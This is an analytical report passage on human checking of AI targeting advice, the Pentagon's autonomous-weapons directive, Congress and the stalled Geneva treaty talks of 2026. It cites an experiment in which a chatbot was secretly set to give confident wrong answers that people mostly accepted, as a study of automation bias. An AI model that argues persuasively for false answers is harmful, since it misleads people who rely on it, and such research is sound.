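Language models may be harder to check than image labels because they can argue fluently for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to give either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants consulted it on more than half the puzzles. The paper reports that in the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points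 higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time.

Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. People who trusted AI more accepted its wrong answers more often, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or scored higher on fluid intelligence did so less often. The participants weren't soldiers and the puzzles weren't about war, so the 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often a targeting officer would accept a bad summary. The results do show that people can fail to check an answer even when they have all the information they need to do so.

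### What changes how carefully people check

More time probably helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. With AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the study can't isolate the effect of time. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that Shaw and Nave gave half of 485 people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy generally fell under the time limit, but both groups relied heavily on the chatbot. In another experiment with 450 people, half received immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer. Their performance improved, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

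Describing an AI adviser as thoroughly tested made Horowitz and Kahn's participants about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The West Point cadets responded to this description more clearly than the matched civilians did, and it mattered more to them than whether the adviser was human. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was real. None of these descriptions resembled the confidence score that a targeting screen may show for each target. Such a score can direct attention to doubtful cases, but people may check a wrong target with a high score less carefully than they would if it had no score.

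Experience can make checking better or worse. People with the most AI knowledge relied on the advice least, but a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, recommends planting known faults in the work so that reviewers keep practising, and regularly testing whether they can still do the task without the machine. Armies could do both in exercises.

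Explanations are useful when they give the reviewer something to verify. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation such as "Matches known militant pattern" may reassure a hurried reviewer, but one that lists the date and source of each photograph would let the reviewer notice that the newest is eight years old. The Israeli finding that explanations reduced aversion doesn't by itself show that people checked the advice better, since a persuasive explanation could also lead a reviewer to approve a bad strike.

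A popular remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Participants in both the aircraft and drone studies did this, and many still gave in. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much deciding first helps. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation beforehand, or showing advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. An independent first answer at least leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, but it takes time because somebody has to do the analysis that the software was meant to save.

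A reviewer's first answer also can't include options the reviewer never saw. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends, with AI-assisted work that narrows the options beforehand. Colleagues may not make up for this either. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with a paper checklist.

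### How many errors get through

The number of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve is:

wrong recommendations approved = N × e × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The figures below are all invented. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent are wrong. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of the 50 errors, they approve 30 wrong targets. If better training and evidence raise the catch rate to 80 per cent, they approve 10.

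| Recommendations | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrong recommendations approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 80% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates the effect of these systems on human judgement from their effect on the scale and speed of attacks. In the third row, reviewers check as well as in the second, but they approve five times as many wrong targets because the list is five times as long. The last two rows show that a more accurate system can bring no benefit. It makes half as many errors, but its reviewers relax and catch a smaller share of them.

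A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If one reviewer catches 60 per cent of 50 errors, 20 get through. A second reviewer who independently catches the same share would reduce that to 8. But if both read the same outdated file, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the number could stay close to 20.

The formula doesn't account for correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject. Reviewers could catch every error by rejecting everything, and rejecting even a tenth of the 950 correct recommendations would discard 95 of them. The formula also counts a misidentified empty shed and a misidentified school as one error each.

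### What a convincing field test would measure

Most of the evidence comes from volunteers who faced no real consequences and judged simple images. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly describes research on overseeing AI as largely artificial checking tasks or abstract argument. Even studies of officers often don't measure how well they check a machine's advice. For example, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at US war colleges about their trust in AI in *AI, trust, and the war room*, but trust may not predict whether they would notice a mistake.

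The experiments also differ from real use in how often the advice was wrong. In the aircraft and drone studies, it was wrong about half the time or no better than random, while a fielded system might be wrong once in 20 cases or once in 200. Rare errors are harder to stay alert for, so people could catch a smaller share of them in real use than the experiments suggest, although real stakes could raise that share.

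The US Air Force has run experiments under more realistic conditions. In an August 2025 experiment called DASH 2, AI tools produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of humans alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. An Air Force official told Breaking Defense that the errors in AI-generated plans were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in a later test, at least one AI tool was faster and made fewer errors than American, Canadian and British personnel. Researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, and the Department of War said the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions while keeping humans central. To support the claim that humans stay central, the department would need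 to show how many of the subtle errors they caught.

A convincing test would put serving staff in an exercise with their normal software, workload and shift lengths, and randomly assign some teams to work without the AI. The organisers would plant errors of known kinds, such as old photographs, mistaken identities and civilian sites missing from the no-strike list. They would keep these errors rare and record how many each team caught, how many correct targets it rejected, how long it took and which evidence it opened. They would also count the valid targets and warning signs that the software left out, since most of the experiments above can't detect errors of omission.

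Rejection rates from real operations would add a useful check. If testing shows that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and staff reject only 1 per cent, they can't be catching more than a fifth of the errors.

Armed forces have understandable reasons to keep such results secret. An enemy could learn which decoys fool the software, and lawyers for victims could use a poor catch rate as evidence that commanders knew the checks didn't work. Some records may not exist. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes that military units appoint officers to document both system flaws and user mistakes, much as the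 services already do for accidents. An army that did this could publish its overall catch rate without disclosing which images or decoys had fooled its staff.

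## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It governs how the department's staff design, test, buy and use such weapons. Officers and officials have to obey it, but it isn't a law, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress, a judge or another government.

The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. *Weapons autonomy*, a note the Federation of American Scientists published a week later, quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A replacement took effect on 25 January 2023. The announcement, still on the Department of War website, attributed the revision to changes in the world and the department, and to a routine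 requirement to reissue directives after a certain time. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist quoted earlier, ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy at the time. Breaking Defense reported that he called the new text "not a major policy change".

The 2023 definition drops the word "human" before "operator", but this changes nothing because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The omission would matter a good deal if a later glossary allowed software to be the operator. The revision also set up a working group to help senior officials review weapons, and it requires AI in weapons to follow the department's 2020 ethical principles. One of these is that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

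### Where the directive draws the line

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how specifically a person has chosen the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator has selected an individual target or a "specific target group", which the Department of Defense defines as a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count as a group, so a missile ordered to hit any tank of that model is autonomous.

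Missiles that find their target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the sensor switches on. So a missile's classification can depend on the crew's tactics as well as on its hardware.

Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous too, and supervision alone doesn't exempt them from senior review, as the examples in this table show.

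| Hypothetical system | Category under the directive | Does it need senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that follows a truck the operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munition that attacks any radar of a certain type in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at approaching soldiers | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |
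| Jammer that picks out enemy drones and disables them without force | Autonomous | No |
| Software that recommends targets to staff | Usually outside the directive | No |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |

Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need tightening because people routinely confuse the categories and it's unclear how well they fit new uses of AI. A Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would cover any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. Because of the "or", a drone that spots tanks by itself but waits for permission to fire would count as autonomous.

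CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover Maven, which now falls outside it. But the department's most senior officials can carefully review only a limited number of systems, and under a definition this broad they might end up approving routine software updates.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

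The directive's central standard is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard does not require a person to approve each strike, though many readers think it does. Such a requirement would contradict the rest of the directive, which sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

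A commander can exercise the judgment before launch by deciding what type of object to attack, where, for how long and whether to launch at all. Reviewers look for this judgment in the whole planned process for using the weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". One reason to leave the term open is that the right amount of judgment for a ship's gun, when a sailor has seconds to stop an incoming missile, is different from the right amount for a drone that hunts for hours. But a critic who thinks a weapon has too little human judgment can't point to a numerical minimum that it fails to meet.

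The requirement about time and place is firmer. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within a period and area that fit its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. But the requirement sets no maximum period or area, so a commander who intends a two-week hunt could use a weapon that hunts for two weeks.

The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It allows even weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to outlaw, though they must go through the senior review. Official statements may encourage the mistaken belief that autonomous weapons are banned. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV.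 If that is true, the directive still leaves the department free to change the practice.

### One munition through the process

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the loitering munition from the earlier farmland example, which spends up to two hours searching for a type of radar while jamming prevents anyone from calling it back.

1. **Classification.** "Any radar of this type" isn't a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. It isn't defending a base, ship or vehicle and it kills people, so none of the exemptions applies.
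2. **Approval before development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps to the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review.
3. **Testing.** Engineers check the hardware and software, and testers try the munition in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They might put out decoys, or a civilian weather radar with a similar signal. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
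4. **Approval before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research, and the three officials look at results instead of plans. Lawyers finish their review. The army has to show that operators understand the munition's limits and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
5. **Use.** Commanders must use the munition only as the officials approved it. If engineers change the signal library, testers must check that no critical safety feature has got worse. A substantially different set of targets sends the munition back to the second step.

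This demanding process would probably catch a supplier who replaced the library overnight without telling anyone. The risk to displaced families sheltering in a school beside a radar is harder to address. Since the munition can't get further input from its operator, it has to break off if it can't finish within its limits, but it could hit the radar by the school while staying well inside them. The directive has the three officials consider risks to non-targets but leaves the response to their discretion. They could insist on a ten-minute flight or a camera, or they could accept reconnaissance from half an hour before launch.

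### Exemptions and waivers

Senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones, or devices that disable equipment without force. All of these still need testing and a legal review. Officials must also document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, both before development and before fielding. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

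The waiver is a bigger loophole. In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The duties to test a weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere in the directive, so they should still apply. But under a waiver, three senior officials no longer have to look at the results and agree that they are good enough. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver, doesn't define urgency, and doesn't require the department to tell the public.

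A war in which enemy radars were helping to shoot down American aircraft would clearly count as an urgent need for the farmland munition. The army would also be in a hurry then, and likely to overlook something.

### Trump's order for a new version

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, and none seems to have become public by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to be still in force.

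The memorandum gives mixed guidance on what the new version should contain. The White House wants the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it also orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", so it neither protects the directive's central standard nor requires the department to drop it.

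The memorandum could be stricter than the directive in one respect. The farmland munition would probably not meet a literal reading of the memorandum's requirement that AI systems be controllable, because nobody can monitor the munition once the enemy jams the radio. The department could answer that reprogramming the next munition counts as corrective action.

The department hasn't finished rewriting its rules for autonomous weapons, but its other decisions suggest that it expects to use more autonomy. The targeting doctrine it revised in April states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National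 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day the army issued plans to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles faster.

The public may not see everything that replaces the 2023 text, because the memorandum orders a classified annex for sensitive matters and doesn't require the department to publish the new directive. The department must review the directive every year. Annual reviews are sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but they give every future defence secretary a regular occasion to loosen the rules. The memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, places accountability for AI within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The commanders who want a weapon and the officials who review it therefore answer to the same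 defence secretary.

### What Congress has made binding

Congress sets much of US military policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The acts passed so far mostly require the Pentagon to inform Congress. Section 251 of the act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so members of Congress should learn of a new version even if the public doesn't.

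Under Section 1061 of the 2026 act, the Pentagon must give the committees a description of any weapon covered by a waiver, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The section also adds legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons, according to a summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The reporting requirement makes it harder to waive the review quietly, but a waiver doesn't need the committees' consent, and they can keep what they learn secret.

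The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for 2027, approved in June by 18 votes to 9, would go much further. It would write the directive's review process into law and specify some of what human judgment requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

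The records could be especially useful. After the strikes in Ukraine, investigators had to work out from wreckage and code whether software had chosen the target. A legally required log could settle that question in an American case. The draft also seems stricter about supervision than the directive is. An army lawyer would struggle to explain how anyone could supervise the farmland munition through two hours of jamming.

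O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision, which they credit to Senator Mark Kelly, would effectively override a looser update of the directive. That is probably right, since a statute outranks a department's policy, but the draft still leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. Its ban on lethal force applies where people use AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The same committee is not trying to stop the use of these technologies, since it also urges the Pentagon to use them as much as possible.

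None of this is law yet. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to begin debate on its bill that month. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that staff of the two committees were negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress doesn't pass a final act by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The idea would probably survive, because Democrats will then control both chambers. Jack Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate committee's language on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the committee.

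### The Political Declaration

The United States also tried to spread the directive's approach abroad. In February 2023, three weeks after the revised directive took effect, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague, and it released the final text that November. Governments that endorse the declaration agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems thoroughly, train staff against automation bias, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

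These closely resemble the directive's rules, but they cover military AI in general, including decision-support software that the directive leaves out. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It isn't legally binding and has no inspectors, so a government can endorse it without changing its practices.

It's unclear how much effort the US government still puts into the declaration. RTVI reported that Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States rejects any global scheme for controlling AI. That month, American diplomats helped remove requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" systems from a draft in Geneva. Even without American support, the declaration may still be useful to officials in other countries who want a ready-made list of good practices.

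### How well the Pentagon enforces its own rules

A detailed internal order has some advantages over a treaty. Directive 3000.09 has been in force since 2012, while diplomats are still arguing over how to define autonomous weapons. It covers parts of a weapon's development and upkeep, such as interface design and software updates, that a treaty would probably never mention. A programme manager who ignores it risks losing approval for the weapon, which may be a stronger incentive than a distant threat of prosecution.

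But these advantages depend on department staff doing the work, and there are signs that the department has too few of them. The directive gives the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation a central role in setting testing standards. The Senate draft would give the office more to do, but according to the Arms Control Association, this year's Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

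In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon follows its guidelines for responsible AI. It surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines.

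The survey doesn't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because not all of the ten were weapons and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo, which has less force than a directive. The survey is relevant because the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI strategy. UA.News' *GAO* reported that 29 of the 64 actions in that strategy and its implementation plan were unfinished as of April 2026. The unit responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts, and officials didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the effort didn't meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025.

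The department can also change how strictly it checks weapons without amending the directive. A memo on anti-drone systems, reprinted as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, instructs officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need, and anyone who refuses a request must give written reasons. This may be reasonable, because drones threaten bases and delay leaves them exposed. But many of these weapons are exempt from senior review when an operator supervises them, so the legal and safety checks that the memo speeds up are most of the scrutiny they still get.

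Outsiders can't easily tell whether faster reviews are also worse, because the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has rejected or what conditions it has attached. They also couldn't tell whether an official had blocked a dangerous weapon or approved everything.

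## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A treaty could bind many armies and would be harder to change. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 but have never formally begun to negotiate them. In November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating, but Russia objected, and the conference agreed to spend two more years working on a document that may not be binding.

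### How the CCW works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is mostly a framework. Its five protocols set the rules on particular weapons: fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The most recent protocol was adopted in 2003, and the most recent outright ban, on blinding lasers, was adopted in 1995. Most supporters of new law on autonomous weapons want it to be a sixth protocol.

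The convention's 128 parties meet every year, and every five years they hold a larger Review Conference. They decide by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes unless a delegation objects, even if some governments dislike it. Any deal is therefore likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, as the Associated Press put it in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. States also need consensus on the agenda and the wording of each mandate, so they can lose years before anyone drafts a rule.

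At the 2021 Review Conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to stop a majority from opening negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. States settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022. In 2023 they gave the Group of Governmental Experts the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to complete the task.

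Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, but a state may still have reason to block one rather than stay out, because a widely accepted text can influence how courts and other governments interpret the law for everybody. Türkiye guarded against this in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation stated for the record that accepting the experts' text did not mean acknowledging it as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

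### What changed between December and September

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group of experts, kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 5 September 2026, which was officially still the 4th because In den Bosch had stopped the clock. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

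A week later, delegations discussed the result at a preparatory meeting, which United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records in an automatic transcript. Their statements and In den Bosch's explanations point to these differences:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator | Similar, based on what the system "is capable of" |
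| Prohibitions | No use of weapons that can't comply with IHL, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit; no making or transferring weapons that can't comply | Restrictions on weapons that can't comply with IHL |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Time, area and number of attacks | Limit all three, keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and attack only military objects | Probably limits in some form |
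| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | Probably kept in some form |
| Accountability | Stays with people; states must be able to investigate incidents | Stays with people, with less on how to ensure it |

The two "probably" entries are inferred from the fact that none of the delegations that listed the report's omissions mentioned limits on time and area or the means of deactivation. The ICRC complained that the report mostly recalls general principles instead of giving developers and users specific guidance, so any provisions that remain on these two points are unlikely to be strict.

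The definition is fairly broad. In den Bosch told the experts that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It therefore seems to cover the Patriot air-defence system even while the crew keeps it in manual mode, because the Patriot can also fire by itself. But like the Pentagon's directive, the definition appears to exclude attacks on a specific group of targets that staff have chosen, while covering a weapon that picks its own targets from a whole class. Maven and Lavender fall outside both definitions.

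### Whether "human" still applies to "control"

In the December phrase, "human judgement and control", the word "human" can apply to both nouns. In the September phrase, "control and human judgment", it grammatically applies only to the second, so the phrase doesn't specify who or what exercises the control. Other wording seems to resolve this. During the drafting, a Greek delegate accepted the new phrase because the text "clarifies that such control is exercised by humans", according to another United Nations transcript. Italy's delegation later added that people may exercise it directly or indirectly.

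Indirect control could be minimal, however. An officer who chose a target type and area two hours before the strike might count as exercising it. Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

The new word order looks like a concession to the United States. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American diplomats objected in May 2025 to combining judgement and control "in a single package". They argued that governments interpret such terms differently and that IHL doesn't require the combined term. Israel and Russia also opposed the old phrase, while Britain and Germany supported it.

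### What the negotiators took out

Compared with the December draft, the final report no longer contains:

- the prohibition on using weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit
- the duty not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't comply with IHL
- the requirement that a weapon may not significantly change its own mission without human intervention
- the review of existing weapons after major modifications
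- references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to international law beyond the law that applies in armed conflict.

Campaigners also complained about the loss of the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". Brazil's delegation said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version of the rolling text, but the December draft contains none of the four words. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that observers at an online consultation in January 2026 were already asking where some of them had gone. In den Bosch put them into a paragraph of a later draft, and the ICRC (2026) welcomed them in August. A version of that paragraph, with added clarifications, was still in the text on 3 September but was gone when the experts adopted the report.

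Human Rights Watch (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegation was less specific, complaining that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The American and Russian statements fit this account. The United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how to review modified weapons, and Russia said states should choose their own methods of human control.

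In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer before the last night, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but said they would accept it.

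The cuts would affect the loitering munition over the farmland, which is autonomous under both texts. Under the December draft, the army could not have used it where staff couldn't anticipate and limit its effects, and lawyers would have had to review it again after the supplier replaced its signal library. The September report contains neither rule. Brazil and the ICRC regard the first rule as existing law, so in their view deleting it changed nobody's obligations. The deletion will still make that rule easier to dispute.

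### What the governments want

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding instrument because they think existing law is enough. In den Bosch told the outlet that supporters of an instrument think new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability, because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

In September the Russian delegation said that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Together, these two requests suit Russia because it has a veto in the CCW.

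American diplomats offered to continue the talks but did not commit to new law. They asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions each year, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. By November they were proposing a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*. They said they wanted a long mandate because the legal and technical questions are difficult. The questions are difficult, but the same delegation had just helped to postpone several of them. The United States is also wary of UN rules on military AI in general. In 2025 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

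China's statement in September was a few sentences long and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In 2021 Human Rights Watch had counted China among the countries calling for new law, but China wanted that law to cover only the use of autonomous weapons, which would leave China free to develop and build them. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

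Türkiye, where the company STM makes the Kargu-2 drone, was blunter than Russia or the United States. Its delegation said the experts' work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.

On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at once and wanted to finish within a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Austria had said in September that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Ireland called a simple extension "no longer appropriate", and Brazil wanted a binding protocol. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days at most if states only wanted to repeat the last ten years' discussions.

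#### Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine

Press accounts conflict on the European positions. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian article, lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a new binding law, but it also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

For France and Germany, the record supports the second claim. Unlike Britain, both were among the 44 states behind a joint working paper on the talks in November 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In September 2026 France's delegation said the next mandate could be to negotiate, though it would accept another that everyone could agree on. At the conference it tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Germany's foreign ministry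 said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus but did not rule out supporting a different mandate, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost from the German technology site heise online. Both governments would therefore accept binding rules without insisting on them.

Britain's position is less clear. Its September statement praised the experts' report and asked for a mandate with "broad support" inside the CCW, but did not mention negotiations or binding rules. The statement neither supported nor opposed a treaty.

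LB.ua, which also relies on the Guardian, reports that Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one. The evidence for Ukraine's position is weaker because its diplomats did not speak in the September debate on autonomous weapons and it was not among the 44 states behind the joint paper. Ukraine would have reason to be cautious about a protocol, since its own forces are testing drones that choose their targets.

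#### The vote in New York

In October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine countries abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The year before, 156 states had backed a resolution on the same subject, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots.

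A government can vote for talks about rules without wanting a ban, or even a binding treaty, so the vote doesn't show that 163 states want a ban, as HeadTopics reported in its German headline. More than 100 states favour a new treaty, according to LB.ua. By early September, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of those were parties to the CCW. That is a majority of the parties, but the CCW doesn't make decisions by majority.

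### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November and stalled before noon. It couldn't adopt an agenda because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, moved the discussion into closed session. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its drones in Ukraine.

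The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports the campaign for a treaty, and some of the account comes from conversations in the corridors. The Associated Press and the Guardian agree with it about the outcome. The draft mandate changed as follows:

| When | What states would do |
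| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps "consider and formulate", a "protocol", or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
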